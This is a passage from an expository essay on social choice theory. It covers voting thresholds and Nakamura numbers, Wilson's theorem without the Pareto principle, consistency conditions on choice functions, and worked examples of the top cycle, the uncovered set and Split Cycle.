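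No algorithm can apply this rule to every coalition, because however many people it has checked, two more might be missing further down the list. Kumabe and Mihara call a simple game computable if an algorithm can decide whether any given coalition wins, using a program that identifies the coalition's members. They prove that a computable game without a veto holder has a finite Nakamura number. The result about strong games also holds for computable games with infinitely many people.

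### How often a rule fails, and what a high threshold costs

The Nakamura number is based on the worst possible profile and doesn't measure how likely that profile is. With nine voters, three options and a threshold of six, a cycle needs 18 supporting votes, six for each of its three comparisons. Each voter can supply at most two, so all nine must hold rankings that follow the cycle, with exactly three voters on each of the three such rankings. If each voter is equally likely to hold any of the six rankings without ties, a cycle occurs in about one in 3,000 profiles.

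Under majority rule, the same voters produce a cycle in 7.8 percent of profiles, more than 200 times as often as with a threshold of six, yet both rules have a Nakamura number of 3. If a committee of nine sometimes has to choose among three options and has a fallback for the rare cycle, I would prefer a threshold of six to a threshold of seven. Seven rules out cycles among three options, but it leaves 82 percent of pairs tied in the same model, compared with 49 percent for six.

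A group may know enough about its voters' preferences to use a lower threshold. In *Voting Majority Sizes*, Rosenthal (1975) treats this as an optimization problem, where the aim is to find the smallest majority that leaves at least one option unbeaten for any number of voters, given explicit restrictions on the preferences they might have. For example, a simple majority is enough if the options lie on a line and everyone prefers those nearer to their own ideal point.

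But worst-case failures can also be common. When policies vary in two or more dimensions and the number of voters is odd, majority rule usually has no unbeaten policy. Richard McKelvey showed in the 1970s that a series of majority votes can then typically lead from any policy to any other.

Raising the threshold prevents these cycles but, like a veto, favors the status quo. If the nine voters in the running profile start with c and keep it until another option beats it, b replaces c under a threshold of seven but not eight.

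The required majority also rises quickly with the number of options. It must exceed 75 percent for four options, 80 percent for five and 90 percent for ten. Holliday and Kelley consider such thresholds impractically high for many votes with more than a few options.

A group can instead keep majority rule and shorten the menu to two options, which can never produce a cycle. This gives considerable power to whoever draws up the shortlist. Suppose three voters hold each of the rankings that produce the cycle. Someone who wants a to win can leave out c, because a beats b by 6 to 3. Leaving out a instead makes b win, and leaving out b makes c win.

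## Dropping the Pareto principle: Wilson's theorem

Nearly every result so far has assumed weak Pareto, under which society follows any strict preference that everyone shares. Few people would give up this condition first, but it can conflict with individual rights. In the decorating example, letting Ann and Bob each decide about their own room led to a cycle only in combination with weak Pareto. Without weak Pareto, society could ignore their shared preferences and leave each room to its owner. Sen took conflicts like this as a reason to doubt the Pareto principle.

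In *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity*, Mossel (2009) points out that unanimity is also not a natural requirement when a group wants to count some opinions negatively. For instance, an investment club might treat advice from a member with a terrible record as a reason to do the opposite.

In 1972 the economist Robert Wilson proved that weak Pareto is not what forces a dictator on the group.

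### Three possibilities

Wilson replaced weak Pareto with weak non-imposition, which requires that, for all options x and y, x R y holds at some profile. A rule violates this only if it ranks some option strictly above another whatever the voters' preferences. Every rule that satisfies weak Pareto also satisfies weak non-imposition, and so does the rule that ranks all options as tied at every profile.

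Suppose there are at least three options and finitely many people, and a collective choice rule satisfies unrestricted domain, social ordering, independence and weak non-imposition. By Wilson's theorem, one of the following is true.

- Universal indifference: all options tie at every profile.
- The rule has a dictator.
- The rule has an inverse dictator, a person whose strict preference for any x over any y makes y P x, whatever the others want.

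In the nine-voter example, voter 1 ranks a, b, c. If voter 1 is an inverse dictator, society ranks c, b, a, whatever the other eight voters prefer. Voter 1 would probably learn to submit the reverse of their true ranking, and would then get the same results as a dictator.

The theorem also means that the investment club can't weigh the unreliable member's opinion against the others'. Either the club's ranking reverses all of that member's strict preferences, or that member's opinion can matter only when somebody else is indifferent.

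### When the dictator is indifferent

A dictator determines how a pair is ranked only when they strictly prefer one option to the other. *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2009) illustrates this with a company ranking x, y, z and w. The chief executive's strict preferences always prevail. If the chief executive is indifferent between x and y, another executive decides, and if that person is indifferent too, x goes above y. If the chief executive is indifferent between z and w, the other employees take a majority vote. To complete the rule, we can rank either of x and y above either of z and w whenever the chief executive is indifferent between the two. The rule then satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship.

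But the chief executive can't delegate pairs freely. If three different people decided x against y, y against z and x against z, their decisions could form a cycle when the chief executive was indifferent among x, y and z. A Borda count can't settle the chief executive's ties either, because such a rule violates independence, as Tanaka (2003) notes in *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition*. Mossel and Tamuz worked out exactly which arrangements are possible. The rule that takes over when the chief executive is indifferent must itself return a ranking and satisfy independence, so Wilson's results apply to it too.

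### Murakami's version

Yasusuke Murakami had proved almost the same theorem in 1968. He assumed strict non-imposition, which requires x P y, and not just x R y, at some profile for all distinct x and y. This excludes universal indifference, so the rule must have a dictator or an inverse dictator. (Different writers use the name "citizens' sovereignty" for the weak condition and for the strict one, which doesn't help.)

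Holliday and Kelley (2020) show, in *A note on Murakami's theorems and incomplete social choice*, that if a transitive rule with unrestricted domain satisfies independence and weak non-imposition, and ever ranks one option strictly above another, it also satisfies strict non-imposition. Some later writers were therefore mistaken in calling Wilson's theorem stronger because its condition is weaker.

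To see why, suppose x P y at some profile, and we want a profile where x P w. By weak non-imposition, y R w at some other profile. We give each person their view of x and y from the first profile and their view of y and w from the second; some ranking always fits both. Then x P y and y R w, so x P w. The other pairs are similar.

### A short proof from Arrow's theorem

Malawski and Zhou's *A note on social choice theory without the Pareto principle* (1994) gives a short proof of Wilson's theorem. It shows that any rule meeting Wilson's conditions is universally indifferent, satisfies weak Pareto, or satisfies the reverse of weak Pareto, so that y P x whenever everyone strictly prefers x to y. Arrow's theorem then implies that the rule has a dictator in the second case and, when applied to the reversed social ranking, that it has an inverse dictator in the third, someone whose strict preferences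 society always reverses.

The key step in Holliday and Kelley's proof is that a rule can't treat unanimity differently on different pairs. Suppose the nine voters' rule isn't universally indifferent, and a R b when all nine prefer a to b. By strict non-imposition, b P c at some profile, possibly one where voters 8 and 9 prefer b to c and the other seven prefer c to b. We now put a at the top of every ranking.

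| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | a, c, b |
| 8 and 9 | a, b, c |

Everyone prefers a to b, so a R b. The voters' views of b and c haven't changed, so b P c by independence, and a P c follows by transitivity. Since all nine prefer a to c here, independence implies that a P c whenever everyone prefers a to c. It doesn't matter which voters prefer b to c, because b and c can come in any order below a.

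We started with a R b, which allows a tie, and got a strict preference on another pair. To go from a over c to b over c, we put c at the bottom of every ranking and use a profile where b P a. Repeating these two steps covers every pair, so the rule satisfies weak Pareto and has a dictator.

Because R is complete, the only other possibility is that b R a when everyone prefers a to b. We then take a profile where c P b and again put a at the top of every ranking. Now c P b and b R a, so c P a although everyone prefers a to c. The reversal spreads to every pair in the same way. Turning all the social rankings upside down gives a rule that satisfies weak Pareto, and its dictator is the original rule's inverse dictator.

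The *Journal of Economic Theory*, which had published Wilson's paper, also accepted Malawski and Zhou's. Then Bernard Monjardet told them at a conference in Caen that Murakami's book already contained what they called a weak version of their main result. They withdrew the paper and published it in *Social Choice and Welfare*, hoping to make the result better known. Holliday and Kelley argue that Murakami's version was no weaker than Malawski and Zhou's.

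### Rankings by fiat

If we drop even weak non-imposition, society may rank some options above others whatever individuals prefer. Wilson proved that the options then divide into blocks, and every option in a higher block beats every option in a lower one at every profile. No pair inside a block has a fixed strict order, so a block of three or more options meets Wilson's conditions by itself and has a dictator, an inverse dictator or universal indifference. Different blocks can have different dictators. A block of two can use majority rule or almost any other rule, because two options can't form a cycle.

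This lets Ann and Bob keep control of their rooms. Suppose their rule always ranks a and b above c and d, but lets Ann choose between a and b and Bob choose between c and d. Ann still ranks the plans d, a, b, c, and Bob ranks them b, c, d, a.

| Pair | Ann prefers | Bob prefers | What decides | Society prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | b | Ann | a |
| c and d | d | c | Bob | c |
| a and c | a | c | fiat | a |
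| a and d | d | d | fiat | a |
| b and c | b | b | fiat | b |
| b and d | d | b | fiat | b |

The result is the ranking a, b, c, d. The rule returns a full ranking at every profile, satisfies independence and has no dictator. But here it ranks a above d, although both Ann and Bob prefer d to a.

It works only because Ann's pair and Bob's pair have no plan in common. Suppose instead that each room can be red or blue, and each owner decides between any two plans that differ only in their own room. Ann wants the rooms to match and Bob wants them to differ. With Ann's colour written first, red-red beats blue-red because of Ann's preference, blue-red beats blue-blue because of Bob's, blue-blue beats red-blue because of Ann's, and red-blue beats red-red because of Bob's. This cycle arises without weak Pareto. Gibbard published an example of this kind in 1974.

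Mossel proves a general theorem, which Salvador Barberà had found earlier, for rules that allow no ties in individual or social preferences. If one person can sometimes change the social preference between a and b, and a different person can sometimes change it between b and c, then some profile produces an intransitive social preference. So dropping weak Pareto resolves the conflict with rights only when different people's rights concern separate sets of options.

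Some imposed rankings are easy to defend. A constitution might put every lawful policy above every unlawful one, even if all the voters would prefer an unlawful policy. But the voters still have to choose among the lawful policies. If there are at least three of these and none has a fixed place above another, the social ranking of them must again be one of Wilson's three possibilities.

Majority voting can therefore decide a pair only when its two options form their own block. With four options, it can decide at most two of the six pairs, and with ten options, at most five of the 45. Even this requires the rule to treat options differently. *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments* (Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton, 2004) credits Bengt Hansson with proving in 1969 that if a rule also treats all people alike and all options alike, it must always be indifferent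 among all options. Equal treatment of people excludes both kinds of dictator, and equal treatment of options excludes imposed rankings.

### Weaker social relations without weak Pareto

The short proof inferred a P c from a R b and b P c. Quasi-transitivity doesn't permit this step, because it applies only when both preferences are strict. Suppose a majority decides between a and b, and every other pair always ties. This rule is complete and quasi-transitive, and it satisfies unrestricted domain, independence and weak non-imposition. It has no oligarchy, but it is of little use to a group that cares about c. Holliday and Kelley use a similar rule, in which one voter decides between a and b, to show that their equivalence between the two non-imposition conditions fails here.

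Strict non-imposition excludes both rules, and with it much of the argument works again. Suppose everyone strictly prefers a to b.

- If this makes a P b, the same profiles extend unanimity to every pair. The rule satisfies weak Pareto and has an oligarchy by Gibbard's theorem.
- If it makes b P a, the reverse of weak Pareto holds on every pair. Turning the social relation upside down then gives a rule with an oligarchy.
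- If it makes a and b tie, the same is true of every pair on which everyone has the same strict preference.

The last case can occur. Suppose x beats y exactly when voter 1 is indifferent between them and voter 2 strictly prefers x. This relation is always quasi-transitive, and any option can beat any other, but x and y tie if everyone strictly prefers x to y.

Holliday and Kelley found the corresponding three cases for transitive social relations that may be incomplete. In one of them, the rule can leave a pair unranked even when everyone has the same strict preference over it. If the rule must compare at least one pair at every profile, that case cannot occur, and the rule has a dictator or an inverse dictator.

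Fountain and Suzumura (1982) studied quasi-transitive rules in *Collective choice rules without the Pareto principle*. In *Quasitransitive Social Choice Without the Pareto Principle*, Williamson divides the options into layers and asks which coalitions can decide, reverse or block comparisons within and between layers.

Under acyclicity, unanimity on one pair implies even less about the others, since a P b and b P c imply only that c doesn't beat a. We can change the last example so that society also follows any unanimous strict preference between a and b, but not on other pairs. Voter 2 still agrees with every strict social preference, so voter 2 has a veto over every pair and the relation is acyclic, but it is no longer always quasi-transitive.

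Such vetoes don't depend on weak Pareto, because the Blau–Deb theorem doesn't assume it. Kelsey's *Acyclic Choice without the Pareto Principle* (1984) extended a theorem by Blair and Pollak by replacing weak Pareto with weaker conditions.

Cato (2012), in *Social choice without the Pareto principle*, applied Murakami's method to many of these cases. The method is to find out when a rule must satisfy weak Pareto or its reverse, then use that result to derive an impossibility theorem. Cato obtained such theorems for quasi-transitivity, acyclicity, Suzumura consistency, semi-transitivity and the interval-order condition.

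### What weak Pareto adds to Arrow's theorem

Mossel and Tamuz give formulas for the number of rules that satisfy unrestricted domain, social ordering and independence. With two people and three options, there are 118,825 such rules.

| Kind of rule | Number |
|---|---|
| Universal indifference | 1 |
| Dictator | 366 |
| Inverse dictator | 366 |
| Some option always ranks strictly above another | 118,092 |

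Each person is the dictator under 183 rules, which differ only in what happens when that person is indifferent. Requiring weak Pareto leaves only the 366 rules with a dictator.

Nearly all the rules that weak Pareto excludes have an imposed ranking. Six of them fix the whole ranking, and the rest fix one option at the top or bottom and use some rule for the other two. That rule can be majority voting, but the group gains little from it. If c is always at the bottom, the group is in effect choosing only between a and b. If c is always at the top, the vote between a and b can't affect the group's first choice unless c becomes unavailable.

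Among the 733 rules without an imposed ranking, weak Pareto excludes only universal indifference and the inverse dictators. Malawski and Zhou conclude that the condition is "virtually redundant" in Arrow's theorem. Instead of weak Pareto, Arrow's original 1951 version assumed strict non-imposition and positive association, which requires that an option not fall in the social ranking when people move it up in their own. Positive association excludes inverse dictators.

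*On the Arrow and Wilson impossibility theorems* (Campbell and Kelly, 2003) gives examples of restricted domains on which one of the two theorems holds and the other fails. But Bordes and colleagues show that Wilson's theorem still holds on many domains that economists use, including some where people care only about their own consumption.

Weak Pareto also matters more if we relax independence. Under a weaker version of independence, people's rankings of other options can turn a strict social preference into a tie, but cannot reverse it. Holliday and Kelley note that impossibility results remain if this is the only change to Arrow's conditions. Coban and Sanver, in *Social Choice without the Pareto Principle under Weak Independence*, show that if we also weaken the Pareto condition, society can have a full ranking without concentrating power in one person.

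## Replacing the ranking with a choice function: tests of consistency

A group that only has to make choices doesn't need a social relation. It can use a choice function C, which picks the acceptable options C(S) from each menu S. The theorems so far are about relations. A choice function that doesn't come from one may escape them, depending on how consistent the group's choices from different menus have to be.

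### Five conditions

In the nine-voter profile, four voters rank a, b, c, three rank b, c, a, and two rank c, a, b. The table shows what they accept from each menu if they pick the option with the most first places among those available, or the unbeaten options under thresholds of six, seven and eight votes. In the second row, two friends are choosing a holiday. One ranks a, b, c and the other c, b, a, and they accept any place that is at least one friend's favourite among those available.

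| Method | From a and b | From b and c | From a and c | From all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most first places | a | b | c | a |
| Either friend's favourite | a, b | b, c | a, c | a, c |
| Unbeaten, six votes to win | a | b | a, c | a |
| Unbeaten, seven votes to win | a, b | b | a, c | a, b |
| Unbeaten, eight votes to win | a, b | b, c | a, c | a, b, c |

Contraction consistency, which Sen called alpha, says that if the group chooses an option from some menu, it also chooses it from any smaller menu that contains it:

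if S ⊆ T, then C(T) ∩ S ⊆ C(S).

Counting first places violates alpha here, because the voters choose a from all three options but c from a and c. The other four rows satisfy it.

Expansion consistency, or gamma, works in the opposite direction. If the group chooses an option from each of two menus, it must choose it from the two combined:

C(S) ∩ C(T) ⊆ C(S ∪ T).

The two friends violate gamma. They accept b when the only alternative is a, and also when the only alternative is c, but they reject it when all three places are available because it is neither friend's favourite.

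Sen's beta is about options that tie. If the group accepts x and y from a small menu, then on a larger menu it must accept both or neither:

if S ⊆ T and C(S) ∩ C(T) is not empty, then C(S) ⊆ C(T).

With a threshold of seven votes, the voters accept both a and c when only those two are available. When b is also available, they still accept a but not c, because b beats c.

The Aizerman condition, which takes its name from the Soviet control theorist Mark Aizerman, says that removing rejected options should not make other rejected options acceptable:

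if C(T) ⊆ S ⊆ T, then C(S) ⊆ C(T).

With a threshold of six, the voters accept only *a* from the full menu. If *b* withdraws, they also accept *c*, because only *b* beat it.

The last condition is path independence, which the economist Charles Plott proposed in the early 1970s. A group may split a long menu into parts, choose from each part, and then choose among the survivors. Path independence requires the result to be the same as if it had chosen from the whole menu at once:

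C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)).

Suppose again that a win takes six votes. If the voters compare b with c first, b beats c and then loses to a, so only a is left. If they compare a with b first, b loses before they can compare it with c, and a and c then tie. Someone who wants c can therefore give it a chance by setting the agenda. Plott thought that Arrow had insisted on a ranking largely to prevent this kind of manipulation, and that path independence would prevent it without a ranking.

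### Which choice functions are relations in another form

With three options, a group has three possible choices from each pair and seven from the full menu, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 choice functions. The last column of the table shows how many satisfy each combination of conditions. The equivalences hold for any finite set of options. *Arrovian independence and the aggregation of choice functions* (Kretz and Puppe, 2025) collects most of them.

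| Conditions | Equivalent to | Number on three options |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha and beta | A complete and transitive ranking | 13 |
| Alpha, gamma and Aizerman | A complete and quasi-transitive relation | 19 |
| Alpha and Aizerman | Path independence | 22 |
| Alpha and gamma | A complete and acyclic relation | 25 |
| Alpha alone | No single relation | 49 |
| Gamma alone | No single relation | 93 |

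Sen proved the equivalence for alpha and gamma in 1971. Suppose a choice function satisfies both, and let x R y mean that x is in C({x, y}). If x is in C(S), then alpha puts x in C({x, y}) for every y in S, so nothing in S beats x. Conversely, if nothing in S beats x, then x is in C({x, y}) for every y in S. The union of these pairs is S, so applying gamma repeatedly puts x in C(S). The group therefore chooses exactly the unbeaten options. R is complete because the group chooses something from every pair, and acyclic because every menu has an unbeaten option.

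For the other direction, suppose a group always chooses the unbeaten options of some complete and acyclic relation. If nothing in T beats x, then nothing in any subset of T beats x, so alpha holds. If nothing in S or T beats x, then nothing in their union does, so gamma holds.

Alpha and the Aizerman condition together imply path independence. Let U = C(S) ∪ C(T) be the set of alternatives that survive the first round. By alpha, every alternative the group chooses from S ∪ T is in U, and the group also chooses it from U, so C(S ∪ T) ⊆ C(U). Since C(S ∪ T) ⊆ U ⊆ S ∪ T, the Aizerman condition gives C(U) ⊆ C(S ∪ T), and the two sets are equal.

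Path independence is the only row of the table that combines two conditions without guaranteeing a relation. Even so, 19 of the 22 path-independent choice functions on three options come from quasi-transitive relations. The other three are versions of the friends' holiday, each with a different place as the compromise. Aizerman and Andrey Malishevski proved in 1981 that every path-independent choice function, on any number of options, accepts the available options that come first in at least one of a fixed list of rankings, as the two friends do.

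Alpha alone implies that the options can be listed so that the group's choices from any menu include the option on it that comes first in the list. To build the list, let x₁ be an option that the group would choose from the full set X, x₂ one that it would choose once x₁ is gone, and so on until nothing is left. When the group picked the option that comes first among those on the menu, all the others on the menu were still available, so by alpha the group also chooses it from the menu. If the group never accepts more than one option, its choices follow the list, which is a ranking. Holliday and colleagues include this case in their statement of Sen's theorem. A designer who wants both alpha and a single winner from every menu is therefore asking for a ranking, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

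### Changing preferences and changing menus

These conditions differ from Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, though the two are easily confused. Alpha, gamma and the others compare the group's choices from different menus while everybody's preferences stay fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls independence an "interprofile" condition because it compares the verdicts on a pair in different profiles.

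The Borda count shows the difference, because there are two ways to apply it when a candidate withdraws after the vote. Holliday and Pacuit call them global and local choice. In global choice, we keep the scores from the full ballots and pick the remaining candidate with the highest score. In local choice, we erase the withdrawn candidate from every ballot and recompute the scores.

On the full ballots of the nine voters, a and b have 10 points each and c has 7.

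| Candidates still available | Global Borda | Local Borda |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a, b | a, b |
| a, b | a, b | a |
| b, c | b | b |
| a, c | a | c |

Global Borda satisfies alpha, since it applies one ranking to every menu. But it violates independence, because the tie between a and b becomes a win for a if voters 8 and 9 move c down to the middle of their ballots.

Local Borda chooses a over b both before and after this change, because with two candidates the Borda count is majority rule and a wins 6 to 3. It satisfies independence on every pair. But it violates alpha, because it accepts b from all three candidates and rejects b when only a and b are left.

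Holliday and Pacuit prove that global choice satisfies alpha under any acyclic rule, so requiring alpha there excludes none of these rules. They also prove that global and local choice always agree if and only if the rule's comparison of two candidates never depends on who else is on the ballot. The Borda count violates this condition, so it can satisfy either independence or alpha, depending on how we apply it, but not both.

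Arrow seems to have confused independence with consistency across menus. To motivate independence, he gave an example in which two voters rank x, y, z, w and a third ranks z, w, x, y. With four points for a first place, three for a second, and so on, x wins with 10 points and z comes second with 8. If we delete y and count again, x and z tie with 7 points each. Arrow thought deleting y should make no difference, especially as all three voters prefer x to y. But Kretz and Puppe point out that only the menu changes in this example, not the preferences. The example violates beta, because z ties with x on the smaller menu but loses to x on the larger one.

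Arrow's better-known example, in which a candidate dies after the votes are in, has the same problem. Holliday and Pacuit reply that it is at most an argument for local choice. Local Borda does what Arrow asked but still violates alpha.

### Why keeping alpha keeps the trouble

In Condorcet's cycle, one voter ranks the options a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and the third ranks them c, a, b. A rule that treats voters and options equally must choose all three options. Alpha then requires it to choose b when only a and b are available. But two of the three voters prefer a to b, so majority rule chooses only a. Holliday and colleagues conclude that alpha is unacceptable for anyone who wants equal treatment and majority rule between two options.

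Replacing majority rule with another way of picking one winner from each pair doesn't help much. Given equal treatment, the only alternative for these three voters is to let the minority win every pair. The rule then chooses only c from b and c, although alpha requires b to be chosen as well.

Dropping equal treatment and keeping majority rule doesn't help either, because every option in the cycle still loses to another on some pair.

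When one option beats every other by majority, a group can simply choose it. Horan and colleagues show that, on profiles with such an option, choosing it is the only rule that satisfies both May's conditions for majority rule and a contraction condition due to John Nash. But a rule for all profiles must also handle majority cycles.

One response is to apply alpha to the winners as a group instead of one at a time. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* develops versions of alpha and gamma that do this. The new version of alpha requires, roughly, that removing losers leave the set of winners unchanged. The three-voter cycle has no losers to remove, so this condition does not restrict the choice between a and b.

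Another response keeps alpha but makes it harder for an alternative to win a pair. Blair, Bordes, Kelly and Suzumura examined what this can achieve in a 1976 paper, reprinted in Suzumura's *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007). They required a rule to return a choice function for every possible profile and restated Arrow's other conditions in terms of choices from pairs. Weak Pareto and the definition of a dictator now require C({x, y}) = {x} instead of x P y, and a veto for x over y means that x is in C({x, y}). Independence applies only to choices from pairs.

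They also used positive responsiveness, under which one person's change of mind is enough to break a tie between two options. They proved that with at least three options, no rule satisfies weak Pareto, independence and all the conditions in any one row of this table.

| Minimum number of voters | Consistency condition | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Path independence | Nobody has a veto |
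| 3 | Path independence | Positive responsiveness, no dictator |
| 4 | Alpha | Positive responsiveness, nobody has a veto |

The proofs recover a relation from the choices on pairs. Suppose a path-independent group chooses a over b and b over c. If it starts with b and c, b survives and then loses to a, so the final choice is a. If it starts with a and b, the final round is between a and c, and by path independence it must also end with a alone. So the group chooses a over c, which makes its choices from pairs quasi-transitive, even if its choices from larger menus don't come from any relation. By Gibbard's theorem, the group then has an oligarchy.

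Suppose the group satisfies only alpha. It can't choose b from the full menu, because it rejects b when only a and b are available, and it can't choose c for the same reason. So it must choose a, and by alpha it must also accept a when the only alternative is c. The same argument works for longer chains, so the choices from pairs can't form a cycle.

So the earlier results on acyclic rules, including the limits on voting thresholds, also apply to pairs. If nine voters decide pairs by a fixed threshold and there are three options, alpha requires a threshold of at least seven, however they choose from the full menu. A group of any size can satisfy path independence by accepting everyone's favourites, as the two friends do, but then every person has a veto over every pair. Blair, Bordes, Kelly and Suzumura concluded that the demand for a social relation did not cause the impossibilities, since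 they remain without it.

### Alpha without gamma, and gamma without alpha

Several relations together can describe a choice function that satisfies only one of the two conditions, but no single relation can. *Weak rationalizability and Arrovian impossibility theorems for responsive social choice* (Duggan, 2019) gives a description for each condition.

Alpha requires a fixed collection of acyclic relations, sorted into bundles. The group accepts an option if, in at least one bundle, no relation ranks anything on the menu above it. In the holiday example, each friend's ranking is its own bundle.

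For gamma, there is one relation for each menu. If x beats y on a menu, x must still beat y when other options are removed, but may no longer beat y when options are added. Brandt and Dong (2022), in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions*, call this local rationalizability. They trace the result to work by Aizerman in 1985 and a theorem that Christopher Tyson published in 2008, which Duggan apparently didn't know about.

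This arrangement guarantees gamma. Suppose the group accepts x from both S and T. If some y in the combined menu beat x, y would also beat x in whichever of S and T contains y, so the group would have rejected x there.

The nine voters' choices by first places are an example. Majority rule settles each pair, so a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. On the full menu, we let c's narrow 5 to 4 win over a lapse and keep the other two. Then a is the only unbeaten option, although c still wins when only a and c are available. These are the choices in the first row of the opening table, and they satisfy gamma. (Counting first places doesn't satisfy gamma at every profile, but some other voting rules do.)

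So gamma is compatible with majority rule on pairs, because an alternative that loses on a pair can still be chosen from a larger menu. Under alpha, if the group rejects y when only x and y are available, it must reject y from every menu that contains x, so a majority cycle leaves nothing to choose. Brandt and Dong report that alpha now seems to be the main cause of the impossibility theorems, while gamma and even stronger expansion conditions seem much less harmful.

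This approach has limits. Duggan considers delta-star, a condition somewhat stronger than gamma. If a rule satisfies delta-star, Pareto optimality, independence and a form of positive responsiveness, then some individual has nearly dictatorial power. Holliday and colleagues found that rules satisfying gamma leave more ties. No rule can satisfy gamma, treat voters equally and candidates equally, and choose a single winner whenever the profile lacks the kind of symmetry that forces a tie.

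Kretz and Puppe even find a setting in which gamma is more harmful than alpha. In their model, each person submits a choice function instead of a ranking. Whether the group accepts x from a menu depends only on who would accept x from that same menu, and extra support never hurts x. With at least four options, gamma then gives one person control over every menu except the full one. Path independence allows oligarchies, and alpha alone allows some voting thresholds. But the model's requirement that each menu be decided only by votes on that menu is much stronger than Arrow's independence condition. It prevents a group from using votes on pairs to decide what to accept from a longer menu, as rules that follow pairwise majorities and satisfy gamma typically do.

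### Two halves of Arrow's condition

In 1959 Arrow found a single condition that is equivalent to having a ranking. If S ⊆ T and the group chooses at least one member of S from T, then

C(S) = C(T) ∩ S.

The equation C(S) = C(T) ∩ S combines two inclusions. The first, C(T) ∩ S ⊆ C(S), is alpha. The second, C(S) ⊆ C(T), is a condition that Georges Bordes studied separately in 1976 and that economists now often call beta-plus. Beta-plus is stronger than Sen's beta, which applies only when the group chooses some option from both menus, and it also implies gamma and the Aizerman condition.

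Suzumura's *Remarks on the Theory of Collective Choice* (1976) compares the consequences of the two halves. Suppose the group chooses x over y when only those two are available.

- By alpha, the group never chooses y from a menu that contains x.
- By beta-plus, the group never chooses y from a menu that contains x unless it also chooses x.

These consequences look almost the same, but Suzumura proved that with at least four voters, no rule can satisfy unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, independence, positive responsiveness and the absence of vetoes while also meeting the requirement that follows from alpha. Some rules satisfy these five conditions and the requirement that follows from beta-plus.

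If the nine voters decide every pair by majority rule, the two requirements give different results. Under the stricter one, a excludes b, b excludes c and c excludes a, so no option is left. Under the looser one, the voters can choose b only if they also choose a, a only if they also choose c, and c only if they also choose b, so they must choose all three.

Suzumura warned that the looser requirement doesn't remove every paradox. Suppose Ann and Bob use it to choose among their four decorating plans, and refuse any plan if both of them prefer another available one. Ann ranks the plans d, a, b, c and Bob ranks them b, c, d, a. They must refuse a because both prefer d, and they must refuse c because both prefer b. Ann's control of her own room makes a beat b, so they can choose b only along with a. Bob's control of his room makes c beat d, so they can choose d only along with c. Since they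 have already refused a and c, they can't choose any plan.

Bordes had taken the group's choices from pairs as given and asked how to extend them to larger menus. If majority rule decides the pairs, many choice functions satisfy beta-plus, including one that accepts every option on any menu of three or more. Brandt and Dong restate Bordes's result that one of these functions, the top cycle, always accepts the fewest options. It accepts an option if a chain of majority wins or ties leads from it to every other option on the menu. For the nine voters, the top cycle still accepts all three options, whereas gamma, which is weaker than beta-plus, allowed them to choose a alone.

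## Choosing winners without a ranking: three rules worked through

When a majority prefers one option to each of the others, the top cycle, the uncovered set and Split Cycle all choose that option alone. They differ in how they handle cycles. For short menus, you can run all three by hand from a list of pairwise votes.

### The top cycle

The top cycle is the set of options that reach all the others through a chain of majority wins or ties. An option with the most pairwise wins always belongs to it, so the search can start there. The next step is to add any option that beats or ties with one already in the set, and to repeat this until no more options qualify.

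With the nine voters, we can start with a, add c because it beats a, and then add b because it beats c, so the set contains all three options.

With four options it can do something much worse. Suppose there are three voters.

| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | b, c, d, a |
| 3 | c, d, a, b |

Everyone prefers c to d, but the top cycle still includes d. This is because d beats a, a beats b and b beats c, each by 2 to 1, so a chain of wins leads from d to every other option. If the group drew lots among the four options in the top cycle, it would choose d a quarter of the time.

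### The uncovered set

One option covers another if it beats it and every option that beats the first also beats the second. In symbols, x covers y if x beats y and, for every z, if z beats x then z beats y. The uncovered set contains the options that nothing covers. (Several slightly different definitions exist, but they agree when no majority vote can tie.)

To find the uncovered set, we check whether the winner of each majority contest covers the loser. In the nine-voter profile, a beats b but does not cover it, because c beats a and doesn't beat b. The same reasoning applies to the other two majority wins, so no option is covered and the uncovered set again contains all three.

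The uncovered set does better in the example with three voters and four options. There c beats d, and the only option that beats c is b, which also beats d. So c covers d, and the uncovered set is a, b and c. More generally, c covers d whenever everyone prefers c to d. Anyone who prefers a third option to c must also prefer it to d, so any option that beats c also beats d.

### Split Cycle

The top cycle and the uncovered set depend only on which option wins each pair. Split Cycle, a two-step rule developed by Holliday and Pacuit, also uses the margins, meaning the winner's votes minus the loser's in each pair. Steve Eppley and Jobst Heitzig had described close variants on an election-methods mailing list in 2000 and 2004.

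1. In each majority cycle, mark the win with the smallest margin. If several wins tie for smallest, mark them all.
2. After going through every cycle, discard the marked wins. The remaining wins count as defeats, and the group chooses the undefeated options.

In the nine-voter profile, a beats b by a margin of 3, b beats c by 5 and c beats a by 1. Split Cycle discards c's win over a. Then a defeats b and b defeats c, so a is the only undefeated option.

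A threshold of six votes gives the same result here, but it can produce a cycle at other profiles. Split Cycle never produces one, because step 1 marks at least one win in every majority cycle. If voter 4 moves c from last place to first, the voters form three equal blocs and every margin is 3. Split Cycle then discards all three wins and leaves a three-way tie.

It also treats narrow wins differently depending on where they occur. Suppose we add to the original profile an option d that four voters rank first and the other five rank last. Each other option beats d by 5 to 4. These wins count as defeats because d beats nothing and so belongs to no cycle, but c's equally narrow win over a still doesn't count.

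Long menus can contain a great many cycles, but we can find the defeats without checking each cycle. The strength of a chain of majority wins is the smallest margin in it. Then x defeats y exactly when x's margin over y is positive and larger than the strength of every chain leading from y back to x. In the nine-voter profile, c does not defeat a, because c's margin over a is only 1 and the chain from a through b to c has strength 3.

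With the three voters and four options, c's win over d has a margin of 3 and every other win has a margin of 1. Each narrow win belongs to a cycle in which all margins are 1, so Split Cycle discards it. Only c's win over d remains, so the group chooses a, b and c. Split Cycle never discards a unanimous win, because the wins in a cycle can't all be unanimous.

### How the rules agree and disagree

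All three rules treat voters alike and options alike. With three or more voters, nobody has a veto, since each rule chooses only y if all but one of them rank y first.

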